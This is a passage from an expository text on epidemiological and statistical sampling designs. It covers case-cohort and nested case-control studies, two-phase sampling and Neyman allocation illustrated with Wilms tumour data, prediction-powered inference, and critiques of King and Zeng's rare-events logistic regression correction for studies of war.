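*Nested case–control sampling without replacement* (Shin and Saegusa, 2024) illustrates this with ten people, of whom numbers 1, 4 and 6 become cases. Each case gets two controls. Nine other people are at risk when person 1 falls ill, six when person 4 does and four when person 6 does. By chance, person 8 serves as a control twice, and person 6 is a control for person 4 before becoming a case.

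Person 6 has to be eligible because they were at risk when person 4 fell ill. Excluding people who later become cases would bring the sample closer to cumulative sampling, and the result would no longer be the rate ratio.

### Estimating the rate ratio

Analysts of both designs usually fit a Cox model, named after the statistician David Cox. It sets a person's rate at time t to λ₀(t)e^(βx), where λ₀(t) is the rate for someone whose exposure x is 0. The rate ratio is e^β. Given that one person falls ill at time t, the probability that it is person k is

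e^(βxₖ) / Σ e^(βxⱼ),

where the sum covers everyone at risk at that moment, including person k. The unknown λ₀(t) cancels. Multiplying these fractions over all the cases gives the partial likelihood, which analysts maximize to estimate β. The sum is the expensive part, because it requires the exposure of everyone at risk.

In a nested case-control study, the analyst replaces the full sum with a sum over the case and its own controls, which gives the same conditional likelihood as in the matched oestrogen study. In a case-cohort study, the analyst sums over the case and the subcohort members still at risk.

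Suppose the rate ratio is 2 and an exposed child from outside the subcohort dies. If 200 exposed and 500 unexposed members of the subcohort are at risk at that moment, they contribute 200 × 2 + 500 = 900 to the sum, and the child who died contributes 2. With Prentice's weights, the fraction is 2/902. Later weights from William Barlow and colleagues divide the subcohort's 900 by 0.24, giving 2/3,752, close to what the full cohort would give. The choice of weights makes little difference to β, because it changes every fraction by nearly the same factor.

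A child who died but was not in the subcohort enters the sum only at the time of that child's death. If these 241 children were also included in the sums for earlier deaths, the comparison group would contain too many children who were about to die.

### Standard errors

An ordinary conditional logistic regression program gives the right standard errors for a nested case-control study, because the investigators draw new controls for every case. In a case-cohort study, the same subcohort appears in every sum. If it happens to include too many exposed people, all the fractions are wrong in the same direction. The ordinary formula for the standard errors does not allow for this, so analysts need a robust variance, like the sandwich formula used for the commuter surveys.

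Lu and Ni (2025), in *Causal effect estimation on restricted mean survival time under case-cohort design*, split the variance of an average survival time estimated from a case-cohort sample into two terms. The first would be present even if investigators measured everyone. The second is added by sampling and is proportional to (1 − f)/f, where f is the sampling fraction of the subcohort. This factor is 0 for a full cohort, 3.2 for CHAIN's 24%, and 23 for a sampling fraction of 4.1%.

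That last fraction, 4.1%, is the median across the 32 papers examined in *A Review of Published Analyses of Case-Cohort Studies* (Sharp, Poulaliou and colleagues, 2014). Such small fractions are often adequate because the cohorts are large. The median cohort had 48,532 members, and 4.1% of that is about 2,000 people. Of the 31 papers that used a Cox model, only 20 mentioned weights and only 17 mentioned robust standard errors, though some of the others may have used correct methods without saying so.

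### Several outcomes and ageing samples

A subcohort can serve as the comparison group for any outcome because it is selected without regard to outcome. CHAIN chose the design partly for this reason. The investigators can use the same 767 children to study readmission or growth without paying for a new set of controls. They can also compare the subcohort's nutritional groups with each other and with children from the same communities who were not acutely ill.

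Each control in a nested study is selected for a particular case of a particular disease, but analysts can use controls outside these sets by weighting them. A control's weight is one divided by the person's probability of ever being selected as a control. In the ten-person example, someone at risk for all three cases had a 7/9 × 4/6 × 2/4, or 26%, chance of never being selected. That leaves a 74% chance of selection and gives a weight of 1.35. Someone who left soon after the first case had a 2/9 chance of selection and has a weight of 4.5.

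Pooling the controls in this way usually gives more precise estimates than keeping them in their sets. Shin and Saegusa found that precision improves further if investigators never draw the same control twice, provided they recalculate the weights. Excluding people already drawn raises the others' chance of selection, so the old weights would be too large.

The nested design has an advantage when samples deteriorate in storage. Investigators can match each control to its case on the date of the blood sample and test the whole set in one batch. Storage losses and batch errors then affect the case and its controls alike.

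Sharp and colleagues point out that laboratories can start testing a subcohort before the cases have occurred. This saves time but can create a false difference between the subcohort and the cases. Suppose a protein loses 5% of its concentration each year in the freezer, and the laboratory tests the subcohort after two years and the later cases after four. The cases will appear to have about 10% less of the protein even if it has nothing to do with the disease. The risk was smaller in CHAIN, which recruited for just over two years and followed each child for months. Its samples were stored for a median of 2.2 years before shipment, and half of them for between 1.8 and 2.7 years.

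The length of follow-up also affects precision. In CHAIN, most of the subcohort were still at risk when the last deaths occurred. In a cohort followed for decades, most of the subcohort may have died or moved away before the last cases occur, so few people are left to compare with those cases. A nested study instead draws new controls from whoever remains in the full cohort.

### How many controls per case

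A simple rule gives the value of additional controls. Suppose a study has n cases and M controls per case, and a share p of both groups is exposed because the exposure has no effect. Adding one divided by each of the four counts gives the variance of the log odds ratio:

[1 / (np(1 − p))] × (1 + 1/M).

With unlimited controls, the last factor would be 1. The study's efficiency, meaning the lowest possible variance divided by the actual variance, is therefore M/(M + 1).

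| Controls per case | Efficiency | Width of the confidence interval, compared with unlimited controls |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1.41 |
| 2 | 67% | 1.22 |
| 4 | 80% | 1.12 |
| 5 | 83% | 1.10 |
| 10 | 91% | 1.05 |

By this rule, CHAIN's 658 survivors and 350 deaths give 74% of the precision of testing all 3,101 children, with a third of the tests. A simple random sample of 1,008 children would have given about 33%. Before choosing the sample, Njunge and colleagues calculated that two survivors per death would give at least an 80% chance of detecting a rate ratio of 1.5. Testing more survivors would have been expensive for little gain.

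The rule assumes that cases are scarce. If they are plentiful and the budget covers 1,000 tests, the variance with 500 cases and 500 controls is 0.64 times the variance with 200 cases and 800 controls.

The rule also overstates the efficiency when the exposure is uncommon and has a strong effect. If 10% of controls are exposed and the odds ratio is 8, the exposed controls are the smallest group in the table and contribute most of the uncertainty. The efficiency is 27% with one control per case, 59% with four and 78% with ten.

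Adjusting for other strong predictors can also reduce precision. In *Comparing the cohort design and the nested case–control design*, Austin, Anderson and colleagues (2012) simulated cohorts of 5,000 people with a treatment and six other predictors. With one control per case, the typical confidence interval was 1.83 times as wide as in the full-cohort analysis, and with five it was 1.26 times as wide. Both figures are well above those in the table. They conclude that investigators should analyse the full cohort when data on everyone are already in a database, because sampling then saves almost nothing.

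When everyone's data include something cheap that is related to the costly measurement, investigators can also use it to choose a more informative subset.

### A consortium that uses both designs

The Multi-Omics for Mothers and Infants (MOMI) Consortium studies pregnancy complications among 24,321 women in Bangladesh, India, Pakistan, Tanzania and Zambia. Tang, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Omics for Mothers and Infants (MOMI) Consortium*, explain why it combines the two designs.

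For one group of nutrients, the consortium uses a case-cohort design. It tests women who had any of several complications, including premature birth, stillbirth and pre-eclampsia (dangerously high blood pressure in pregnancy). It also tests a random sample of 5,000 women from the full cohort and 1,000 from the Indian site. The same comparison group serves all the outcomes, and the consortium uses weighting to estimate the risk of each in the whole cohort.

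The consortium uses a nested case-control design for some other tests, including those for a second group of nutrients and for chemical marks on DNA. It compares each woman who had one of the rarer complications with three who gave birth at term. This design requires far fewer tests, and it suits a search for differences between affected and unaffected women, which doesn't require the absolute risk.

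Controls who gave birth at term are sampled at the end of follow-up. A woman who was still pregnant at 30 weeks was at risk of stillbirth at that point, even if she gave birth prematurely at 35 weeks, so density sampling would have made her eligible as a control. Leaving such women out will exaggerate the association between stillbirth and any marker that also predicts premature birth.

The consortium does not pool results from the two designs. If the analysts want to include a marker from the nested study in a model for the whole cohort, they will re-estimate its effect in the weighted case-cohort sample.

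## Wilms tumour: allocating expert pathology reviews

CHAIN's investigators tested every child who died and a random sample of the survivors, although they already knew a good deal about each survivor. Data from the US National Wilms Tumor Study show how much a sample can improve when selection depends on a cheap measurement as well as the outcome.

Wilms tumour is a rare kidney cancer of childhood. Intensive treatment cures most children, but the cancer returns more often if the tumour has an unfavourable histology, or appearance under the microscope. Two of the study's trials enrolled 3,915 children between 1980 and 1994, and 669 of them relapsed. (This count includes children whose cancer progressed or who died from the toxic effects of treatment.) A pathologist at the child's own hospital graded each tumour, and an expert at a central laboratory graded it again. Breslow, Lumley and Wellner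 (2012), in *Inference on Hazard Ratios and Survival Probabilities from Two-Phase Stratified Samples*, compare the two sets of grades:

| | Locally favourable | Locally unfavourable | Local errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert: favourable | 3,418 | 58 | 2% |
| Expert: unfavourable | 115 | 324 | 26% |

The local errors make histology look less important than it is. Of the 382 children with a locally unfavourable tumour, 162 relapsed (42.4%), compared with 507 of the other 3,533 (14.4%). The odds ratio is 4.4. Suppose the local pathologists were equally accurate whether or not the child later relapsed. Let u and f be the risks of relapse for tumours that the expert grades unfavourable and favourable. The expert graded 84.8% of the locally unfavourable tumours and 3.3% of the locally favourable ones as unfavourable, so

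0.848u + 0.152f = 0.424 and 0.033u + 0.967f = 0.144.

The solution is a risk of about 48% for unfavourable tumours and 13% for favourable ones, which gives an odds ratio of about 6.

Expert readings are expensive, but the study obtained one for every tumour. Statisticians can therefore hide most of the expert grades, analyse the rest and compare the result with the one from the full data to see how few readings would have been enough.

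### Choosing tumours by outcome and local grade

In two-phase sampling, investigators first record the outcome and some cheap measurements for everyone. They then buy the expensive measurement for a subset, which they choose using the information from the first phase. The case-cohort design is a simple version that uses only the outcome. Here the investigators could also use the local grade, which divides the children into four cells:

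| | Locally favourable | Locally unfavourable |
|---|---|---|
| No relapse | 3,026 | 220 |
| Relapse | 507 | 162 |

Suppose the budget covers expert reviews for all 669 children who relapsed and 669 who did not. If the investigators choose the children without relapse at random, about 45 of them will have locally unfavourable tumours. They could instead choose 507 with locally favourable tumours and 162 with locally unfavourable ones, matching the numbers among the children who relapsed.

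If the local pathologists were equally accurate for both outcomes, the expert would grade about 2% of the 3,026 tumours and 77% of the 220 as unfavourable. The table shows the resulting standard errors of the log odds ratio, counting only the error from leaving some tumours unread.

| Choice of the 669 children without a relapse | Standard error |
|---|---|
| By outcome alone, with an analysis that ignores local grade | 0.134 |
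| By outcome alone, with weights that restore the known totals of 3,026 and 220 | 0.091 |
| By outcome and local grade | 0.082 |

A sample chosen by outcome alone might contain 35 locally unfavourable tumours or 55, and the estimate would vary with that number. Reweighting removes this error because the investigators know that the cohort has exactly 220 of them. But they would still have only about 45 readings from which to estimate how often the expert disagrees with an unfavourable local grade.

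Choosing by both variables matters more when the analysis divides the children further. To test whether unfavourable histology is more dangerous at advanced stages, investigators need children with unfavourable tumours at all four stages. The 45 tumours would provide about 11 per stage, and the 162 about 40. *Design and analysis of two‐phase studies with binary outcome* (Breslow and Chatterjee, 1999) recommends sampling by outcome and covariates together, with roughly equal numbers in each cell.

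Cain and Breslow (1988), in *Logistic regression analysis and efficient design for two-stage studies*, compare such a balanced design with sampling by outcome alone when a rare exposure is known for everyone and a confounder is expensive to measure. When the second phase included only a small fraction of both cases and controls, the balanced design was 3.3 to 6.5 times as efficient for estimating how much the confounder changes the effect of the exposure. For estimating the effect of the exposure itself, it was sometimes less efficient, with ratios ranging from 0.7 to 4.4.

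### Three ways to analyse the readings

When the sampling fractions depend on local grade as well as relapse, an ordinary logistic regression can give the wrong slopes. The simplest solution is to weight each reading by the number of children it represents. With the 507 and 162 tumours above, the weights are 6.0 for locally favourable tumours without a relapse, 1.4 for locally unfavourable tumours without a relapse, and 1 for all relapses.

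Analysts can improve the weights by calibration, for example by raking, which adjusts them slightly so that weighted totals in the sample match known totals in the cohort. *Two-phase designs in epidemiology* (Lumley, 2024) gives an example from another version of the Wilms data, with 4,088 children. In the full data, the coefficient for stage II disease compared with stage I was 0.77. A weighted sample gave 0.55, with a standard error of 0.20. Calibrating the weights to the number of children at each stage gave 0.78, with a standard error of 0.15. The standard error for unfavourable histology hardly changed, because stage is a weak predictor of the expert's finding. Breslow and colleagues also found that calibration often almost eliminates the sampling error for variables known for everyone. For a variable measured only in the sample, calibration helps moderately if a good substitute is known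 for everyone, and otherwise not at all.

The pseudo-likelihood method that Cain and Breslow describe uses no weights. It applies a separate intercept correction in each stratum j:

log[(n₁ⱼ/N₁ⱼ) / (n₀ⱼ/N₀ⱼ)].

Here N₁ⱼ and N₀ⱼ are the numbers of cases and controls in the first phase, and n₁ⱼ and n₀ⱼ are the numbers selected for the second. The standard errors also need correcting, because the first phase provides information of its own.

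Of the 8,096 heart surgery patients in their example, 144 men and 58 women died, while 6,666 men and 1,228 women survived. The aim is to find out whether women were at higher risk after adjustment for disease severity and other factors. The second phase takes 50 patients from each combination of sex and survival. An ordinary regression on these 200 patients gives a coefficient for female sex of −0.06, because deaths are equally common among the sampled men and women. In the first phase, the odds ratio was (58 × 6,666) / (144 × 1,228), or 2.19, whose logarithm is 0.78. Adding 0.78 to −0.06 gives a corrected coefficient of 0.72.

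The correction also reduces the standard error from 0.30 to 0.19. Using the detailed information on all 8,096 patients would reduce it to 0.17. A sample of 200 patients is enough because the first phase already gives the crude association between sex and death, so the sample is needed only to estimate how much adjustment changes it.

In the Wilms data, the expensive measurement is a better version of the exposure. Cain and Breslow explain that their method still works here if the crude version adds no information about risk once the better version is known. Lumley considers this assumption reasonable for the local grade, which is the crude version.

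A full-likelihood analysis also includes the children whose tumours the expert never read, averaging over the two grades the expert might have given each tumour. For example, the probability that a child with a locally favourable tumour relapses is 0.033u + 0.967f, as in the equations above. The analysis estimates the risks and the accuracy of the local grades together, as the values that make all the data most probable.

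Breslow and Chatterjee found that full likelihood can be substantially more precise than the other two methods, but it relies more heavily on the model than weighting does, as unweighted regression did in the commuter surveys.

### Neyman allocation

Equal numbers in each cell are easy to plan but not usually optimal. The statistician Jerzy Neyman published the rule for the best allocation in 1934. Suppose stratum k contains Nₖ units, and the values of interest have a standard deviation of σₖ. If investigators measure nₖ of them at random, the variance of the estimated total is

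Σ Nₖ²σₖ²/nₖ − Σ Nₖσₖ².

Only the first sum depends on how they divide the budget. One more measurement in stratum k reduces it by about Nₖ²σₖ²/nₖ². If each measurement costs cₖ, the reduction per unit of cost is Nₖ²σₖ²/(nₖ²cₖ). At the best allocation this must be the same in every stratum, since otherwise moving money from one stratum to another would reduce the variance. Setting it equal to a constant and solving for nₖ gives

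nₖ ∝ Nₖσₖ / √cₖ.

Investigators should therefore take more readings where there are more units, where the units vary more and where readings are cheaper.

Suppose they can afford 400 readings in total, split between a stratum of 3,600 tumours with a standard deviation of 0.15 and a stratum of 400 with a standard deviation of 0.5. For a yes-or-no grade, these standard deviations mean that about 2% of the tumours in the large stratum and half of those in the small one are unfavourable. The products Nσ are 540 and 200. If all readings cost the same, the large stratum gets 400 × 540/740, or 292 readings, and the small one gets 108.

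| Allocation | Large stratum | Small stratum | Standard error of the overall share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to size | 360 | 40 | 1.01 points |
| Equal | 200 | 200 | 0.96 points |
| Neyman | 292 | 108 | 0.86 points |

A proportional sample would need about 529 readings to match the Neyman allocation. If a reading in the small stratum cost four times as much, the same budget would buy 230 readings in the large stratum and 43 in the small one.

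To apply the rule to a regression, statisticians use each child's influence, roughly how much the coefficient would change if they removed that child from the data. The error in the coefficient is approximately the sum of these influences, so σₖ becomes their standard deviation within each cell.

In *Optimal sampling for design-based estimators of regression models*, Chen and Lumley (2021) did this for the coefficient of expert-graded histology, adjusting for age, stage and tumour diameter. They drew 2,000 samples of about 1,338 readings under each design and used a weighted analysis.

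| | Children | Random | Balanced with relapses | Neyman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No relapse, locally favourable | 3,026 | 1,034 | 507 | 736 |
| No relapse, locally unfavourable | 220 | 75 | 162 | 144 |
| Relapse, locally favourable | 507 | 173 | 507 | 345 |
| Relapse, locally unfavourable | 162 | 55 | 162 | 113 |
| Standard error from sampling | | 0.103 | 0.089 | 0.083 |

The Neyman design allocates expert readings to about 24% of the children in the largest cell and 65% to 70% of those in each of the others. Reading every relapse is slightly inefficient, because some of those readings would be more useful among the many children who did not relapse. A random sample would need about 1,750 readings to match the Neyman design.

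Reading every tumour would still leave some uncertainty, because the cohort has only 669 relapses. The log odds ratio for local grade has a standard error of 0.114. If the standard error for expert grade is similar, the confidence interval would be about 24% wider with the Neyman design than with readings of all 3,915 tumours, and about 35% wider with a random sample. About a third of the readings would therefore have been enough for many purposes.

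### Sampling in waves

Chen and Lumley calculated this allocation using all the expert grades, which real investigators would not have. The standard deviations it requires depend on those grades and on the coefficients that the study is meant to estimate. Investigators can instead sample in waves. They obtain some of the grades first, use them to estimate the standard deviations, and then allocate the remaining reviews.

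The choice of the first wave matters. *Optimal multi-wave sampling for regression modelling in two-phase designs* (Chen and Lumley, 2020) allocates a budget of 720 readings across eight cells defined by relapse, local grade and trial. The table gives each design's efficiency, which is the variance under the ideal allocation divided by the variance under that design.

| Design | Efficiency |
|---|---|
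| One wave, balanced across cells | 0.60 |
| Two waves, the first balanced | 0.56–0.67 |
| Two waves, the first based on prior estimates | 0.89–1.04 |

A balanced first wave of 120 readings puts 15 in each cell. In a cell where the expert would grade only 2% of tumours unfavourable, there is a 74% chance that none of the 15 will be graded unfavourable. The cell then appears to have almost no variation, and the second wave may include too few readings from it, although the ideal design puts more than half its readings in the two large cells of this kind. A first wave of 600 would give better estimates but would put 75 readings in each cell, when four of the cells should get only 24 to 39.

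Using prior estimates of the coefficients avoids both problems. However, the simulated priors missed the true values by only 0.16 or 0.5 on the log-odds scale, and real investigators' priors might be less accurate.

A balanced first wave worked better in *Optimal multiwave validation of secondary use data with outcome and exposure misclassification* (Lotspeich, Amorim and colleagues, 2023), a study of HIV records. The clinic in Nashville spends over $60,000 a year checking the records of about 4,000 patients. Of the AIDS-related illnesses recorded within a year of starting treatment, 63% were false. The researchers simulated checking 200 of 2,012 records, with 100 in a balanced first wave and 100 allocated using the first wave's results. The variance was 14% lower than with a single balanced sample, 13% lower than with sampling by recorded outcome and 86% lower than with random sampling.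 These figures exclude the simulations in which the method failed (40 of 1,000 for the two-wave design and 118 of 1,000 for random sampling). In separate simulations, a third wave brought no further gain.

### Predictions instead of a cheap grade

The cheap measurement can also be a prediction from a machine-learning model. Prediction-powered inference combines predictions for every item with human labels for a few. To estimate an average, it takes the average prediction ŷ over all N items and corrects it by the average error among the n labelled ones:

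estimate = (1/N) Σ ŷᵢ + (1/n) Σ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ).

The local grades can serve as the predictions. The share of unfavourable tumours is 9.8% by the local grades and 11.2% by the expert's. If the expert reads a random 400 tumours, the correction adds about 1.5 percentage points on average. The corrected estimate has a standard error of 1.0 points, compared with 1.5 points for an estimate from the expert's 400 readings alone. Achieving the same precision without the local grades would take about 800 readings.

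The correction removes the bias even if the predictions are poor, but poor predictions can increase the variance. Analysts can prevent this by multiplying the predictions by a factor estimated from the labelled items. This factor will be close to zero if the predictions are useless. Survey statisticians have long done the same with regression estimators.

Active inference also chooses which items people should label. It is more likely to select an item if the model's prediction is more likely to be wrong, and it weights each error by the inverse of the item's selection probability. This is Neyman allocation applied to the prediction errors. The local pathologists were wrong about 3.3% of the tumours they called favourable and 15.2% of those they called unfavourable, so the best split of 400 readings is 328 from the favourable group and 72 from the unfavourable group. The standard error falls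 slightly, to 0.92 points. No item's selection probability should be close to zero, because a confident mistake by the model would then have an enormous weight.

Yang, Shepherd and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Two‐Phase Sampling Designs for Generalized Raking Estimators With Multiple Parameters*, point out that these newer methods resemble two-phase sampling but generally do not use strata or raking. Their simulations show how the benefits of good predictions and careful sampling overlap. They generated 10,000 records with errors in both outcomes and predictors, and checked 1,000 of them. The table gives the sum of the variances of two coefficients, in thousandths, when the outcomes were only weakly related.

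| Errors in the cheap data | Analysis | Case-control sample, one wave | Optimized sample, four waves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Weighted | 11.75 | 5.24 |
| Small | Raked | 4.84 | 4.06 |
| Large | Weighted | 11.05 | 8.44 |
| Large | Raked | 8.60 | 8.16 |

When the cheaply collected data are accurate, either raking or better sampling alone cuts the variance by more than half, and using both reduces it only slightly more. Each method helps less when those data are poor.

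The best sample also depends on the analysis. If the data available for every patient predict one coefficient's influences well and another's badly, raking already makes the estimate of the first coefficient precise. Yang and colleagues therefore advise choosing the expert readings mainly to improve the estimate of the second. A design meant for a weighted analysis would divide the readings between the two.

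## Wars between states: the rare-events correction

Political scientists who study the causes of war usually analyse pairs of countries, with one record per pair per year. King and Zeng used 303,814 such records, covering every pair since the Second World War. In 1,042 of them (0.34%), the two countries were at war. *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data* (2001) presents the statistical theory, and a companion article, *Explaining Rare Events in International Relations*, covers the applications.

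The two papers argue that researchers collect far too many records of peace. They also argue, separately, that logistic regression underestimates the probability of rare events, even when researchers have not sampled on the outcome.

### Every war and a few peaceful pairs

Many of the 303,814 records describe pairs such as Burkina Faso and St Lucia, which have little to do with each other and no realistic prospect of war. Researchers kept them because they feared a smaller dataset would contain no wars. With so many records to fill in, they could collect only a few crudely measured variables. Some researchers kept only "politically relevant" pairs, such as neighbours or pairs that include a major power, but their results apply only to those pairs.

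King and Zeng proposed a case-control design instead. Researchers would collect every war and a random sample of peaceful records, then correct the intercept or weight the records. Selection bias is easier to avoid here than in a hospital study because investigators can draw both groups directly from complete lists of wars and countries.

King and Zeng advise collecting no more than about two to five peaceful records per war, because each additional one adds less information. Two per war would give 3,126 records, or 1.0% of the full dataset, and five would give 6,252, or 2.1%. They therefore claim that researchers could save up to 99% of their data collection costs, apart from fixed costs. They also report that deleting nearly 300,000 peaceful records from the real data, with the appropriate corrections, changed the substantive conclusions only slightly.

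Researchers can also start with all the wars and an equal number of peaceful records, then add more peaceful records only if the confidence intervals are too wide. The money saved could pay for measuring difficult variables, such as leaders' perceptions, which until then had mostly appeared in qualitative studies of a few conflicts. *Mastering Rare Event Analysis* (2024) replaces the rule of thumb with a calculated sample size and uses simulations to check whether samples of that size have the intended statistical power.

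### Why a small number of events causes bias

The second argument applies to full datasets too. Suppose that samples of 500 records contain 14 events on average, and that one sample has 10 and another has 18. The estimated probabilities are 2.0% and 3.6%, which average to the correct 2.8%. The estimated log-odds are −3.89 and −3.29, which average to −3.59, below the correct value of −3.55. The average is too low because the logarithm falls more when the count drops by four than it rises when the count increases by four.

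King and Zeng give an approximate formula for this bias in a model with one predictor whose slope is already known. The bias in the intercept is about

(π̄ − 0.5) / [nπ̄(1 − π̄)],

where n is the number of records and π̄ is the average probability of an event. For rare events, the numerator is close to −0.5 and the denominator is close to nπ̄, the expected number of events. The bias is therefore roughly −1 / (2 × number of events). With 14 events it is −0.035, which lowers the estimated odds by about 3%. With 1,042 wars it is −0.0005, which is negligible.

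King and Zeng offer this formula only as an aid to understanding. To correct real estimates, they use a more general formula to calculate the bias in every coefficient, then subtract that bias. They also adapted the general formula to weighted regression. In a simulated dataset with 14 events in 500 records and one predictor, the general formula gives a bias of about −0.08 for the intercept and +0.02 for the slope. The intercept's standard error is about 0.38, so chance is a much larger source of error than bias.

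They also illustrate the bias. Suppose war becomes more likely as tension between two countries rises. Thousands of peaceful records show how high tension can go without a war, but a handful of wars will rarely include one that began at the lowest tension at which wars occur. The model therefore places the boundary between peace and war too high and underestimates the probability of war.

However, the bias in an ordinary logistic model is in the log-odds. The model's fitted probabilities add up to the observed number of events, as they did in the Brittany study, so they are not too low on average across the sample.

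### Adjusting for uncertain coefficients

King and Zeng then make a second adjustment, because even the corrected coefficients are estimates. Suppose a model estimates a 1% chance of war between two countries, and the log-odds have a standard error of 0.5. The chance is 0.61% if the log-odds are one standard error lower and 1.64% if they are one standard error higher. These average 1.12%, which is more than 1% because the probability rises further than it falls.

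To take this uncertainty into account, King and Zeng average the probability over the plausible values of the coefficients. The result is approximately π̃ + C, with

C = (0.5 − π̃) π̃ (1 − π̃) v.

Here π̃ is the probability from the corrected coefficients and v is the variance of the estimated log-odds. In the example, C is 0.49 × 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.25, or 0.12 percentage points. The adjustment moves every probability towards one half, and further when the estimate is less certain.

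King and Zeng acknowledge that estimates with C added are biased. Over many samples, random errors in the log-odds already make π̃ too high on average by about C. Subtracting C would give an approximately unbiased estimate, while adding it doubles the bias. King and Zeng recommend adding it anyway because it gave a smaller root mean squared error in their simulations.

### The 128% difference

The simulations used a single predictor X with a standard normal distribution and a slope of 1. King and Zeng varied the number of records from 100 to 20,000 and the intercept from −7 to 1, which made events as rare as 0.15% of records. They generated 1,000 datasets for each combination and compared ordinary logistic regression with their corrected method. The comparison included the relative risk, which is the probability of an event at X = 1 divided by the probability at X = −1.

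With 500 records and 2.8% events, ordinary regression and the corrected method differed by 128% on average. King and Zeng interpret this to mean that if ordinary regression estimated a 10% increase in risk from a treatment, the corrected method would estimate a 128% increase.

The simulation does not support that interpretation. The intercept was −4, so the true probabilities are 4.74% at X = 1 and 0.67% at X = −1, which gives a true relative risk of 7.1. King and Zeng express relative risk as a percentage increase, so a relative risk of 7.1 is an increase of 610%. The 128% is a difference in percentage points on this scale, which corresponds to a difference of 1.28 in relative risk, or about 18% of the true value.

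The correction also tends to work in the opposite direction from the paper's example. At the true coefficients, the second adjustment would raise the lower probability by about 18% and the higher one by about 3%, because risk is estimated less precisely at X = −1, where events are scarce. The relative risk would fall from 7.1 to about 6.2. If the treatment had raised risk by only 10%, the adjustment would raise both probabilities by nearly the same proportion, and the estimated increase would fall only to about 9%.

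A change of 1.28 is worth knowing about, but it is small compared with the uncertainty. With 14 events, a typical 95% confidence interval around a relative risk of 7.1 would run from about 2.3 to 21.

King and Zeng also report differences in absolute risk, such as 3 percentage points in the same setting. Each figure is the largest difference across 31 values of X between −5 and 5, although nearly all the simulated records have values between −3 and 3. The difference for a typical record would be much smaller.

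### The number of events

In *Logistic Regression for Rare Events*, Allison (2012) argues that the reliability of logistic regression depends on the number of events, not their percentage of the data. Many researchers took the work on the rare-events correction to mean that a small percentage is enough to make the method unreliable. Events make up 2% of both a sample of 1,000 with 20 events and a sample of 100,000 with 2,000, but only the first is a problem. The formula for bias in the intercept supports this, since it gives nearly the same bias for 20 events in a sample of 1,000 (−0.0245) as in a sample of 100,000 (−0.0250).

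King and Zeng's simulation results show the same pattern when arranged by the expected number of events:

| Records | Share of events | Expected events | Difference in relative risk (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.1% | 5.5 | 332 |
| 1,000 | 1.1% | 11 | 173 |
| 500 | 2.8% | 14 | 128 |
| 2,000 | 1.1% | 22 | 78 |
| 1,000 | 2.8% | 28 | 63 |
| 20,000 | 0.15% | 30 | 53.5 |
| 2,000 | 2.8% | 56 | 28 |

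Multiplying the last two columns gives between about 1,600 and 1,900 in every row, so the difference is roughly inversely proportional to the number of events. The difference is similar in the samples of 20,000 and 1,000 because both have about 30 events. If the pattern continued to 1,042 wars, the difference would be less than 2 percentage points.

This criticism applies more to how others read the paper than to its mathematics. Allison says that King and Zeng described the problem accurately and proposed an appropriate solution. King and Zeng wrote that sample size and rarity together determine how much information the data contain. They also expected the correction to remain useful as datasets grew, because researchers with more data tend to study rarer events, such as wars instead of lesser military disputes.

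The number of events needed also depends on the number of coefficients. Allison mentions a common rule of thumb of at least ten events per coefficient. Copying events to balance a dataset does not help, because the copies contain no new information. Wang proved that it can make the estimates less precise.

### Does the second adjustment reduce error?

In *Firth's logistic regression with rare events* (2021), Puhr, Heinze and colleagues tested the claim that adding C reduces error. They simulated 1,000 datasets in each of 45 settings, with ten predictors per setting. For the first step, they reduced bias in the coefficients with Firth's method, which King and Zeng had found to give almost the same answers as their own method.

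Adding C gave the largest bias and the largest root mean squared error of the ten methods in almost all settings. With 500 records, about 25 events and weak effects, adding C made the average predicted probability 36% too high. The root mean squared error of individual predictions was 4.8 percentage points, compared with 4.0 for ordinary logistic regression and 4.1 for subtracting C. The gap nearly disappeared when there were many events or strong effects.

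The number of predictors probably explains much of the disagreement. Firth's method has roughly the same effect on the average prediction as adding half an event for each coefficient, including the intercept, and adding C doubles this. With ten predictors and 25 events, the two together add the equivalent of about 11 events. In King and Zeng's main test, with one predictor and about 28 events, they add only two. This cannot be the whole explanation, because King and Zeng say they found similar results in many other simulations. But researchers with several predictors and few events should not assume that the adjustment makes their predictions more accurate.

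The correction to the coefficients has more support. However, the teaching notes *Analyzing Rare Events with Logistic Regression* describe simulations by Leitgöb in which the correction overcorrected somewhat with fewer than about 200 records, while Firth's method remained nearly unbiased.

### Countries that appear in many pairs

The records are not independent, which is a more serious problem for studies of war. If three countries fight three others for four years, that single war produces nine warring pairs and 36 records. The 1,042 records of war therefore contain less information than 1,042 unrelated events would, and corrections for rare events do not account for this.

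Researchers often allow for repeated records of the same pair of states but treat different pairs as independent. Carlson, Incerti and Aronow (2021) point out in *Dyadic Clustering in International Relations* that this would mean Germany's war with Poland in 1939 was unrelated to its war with Britain, although Britain declared war because Germany had invaded Poland.

The remedy extends the sandwich variance used for the commuter surveys. The middle part of that formula, B, sums each record's squared contribution. The extended version also adds the product of the contributions of any two records that share a country. If the model underestimates the risk of war for both the Germany-Poland and Germany-Britain pairs, the product of their errors is positive, which tends to increase the standard errors.

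In *Cluster-Robust Variance Estimation for Dyadic Data*, Aronow, Samii and Assenova (2013) applied this method to a well-known study of military disputes between 1885 and 1991. The data have 39,988 records of 1,178 pairs formed from 146 states. The table shows how the standard errors of four coefficients depend on which records the analyst treats as related.

| Predictor | Coefficient | No records related | Same pair | Any shared country |
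|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two states are allies | −0.595 | 0.069 | 0.175 | 0.265 |
| Shared international organizations | −0.011 | 0.002 | 0.005 | 0.008 |
| No common border | −1.048 | 0.074 | 0.181 | 0.185 |
| Both are minor powers | −0.618 | 0.078 | 0.188 | 0.344 |

If all the records were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio between allies and other pairs would be 0.48 to 0.63. Allowing for countries that appear in more than one pair widens it to 0.33 to 0.93. Alliances still appear to be associated with fewer disputes, but the size of the difference is much less certain. The association with international organizations is no longer significant.

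Carlson and colleagues then reanalysed the studies of country pairs that *International Organization* published between January 2014 and January 2020, except those unsuited to the method. The published standard errors for the main variables were on average about half as large as they should have been. Even so, 67% of the statistically significant findings remained significant.

The true uncertainty may be even greater, because the method treats pairs with no country in common as independent, even though an alliance between two countries can prompt their rivals to form one. The method also needs a reasonable number of countries, and in Aronow and colleagues' simulations it was reliable with about 50 to 100. They also tried to fit a model with a random effect for each country and pair, but it produced no estimates after days on a university computing cluster.

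### Countries with no wars

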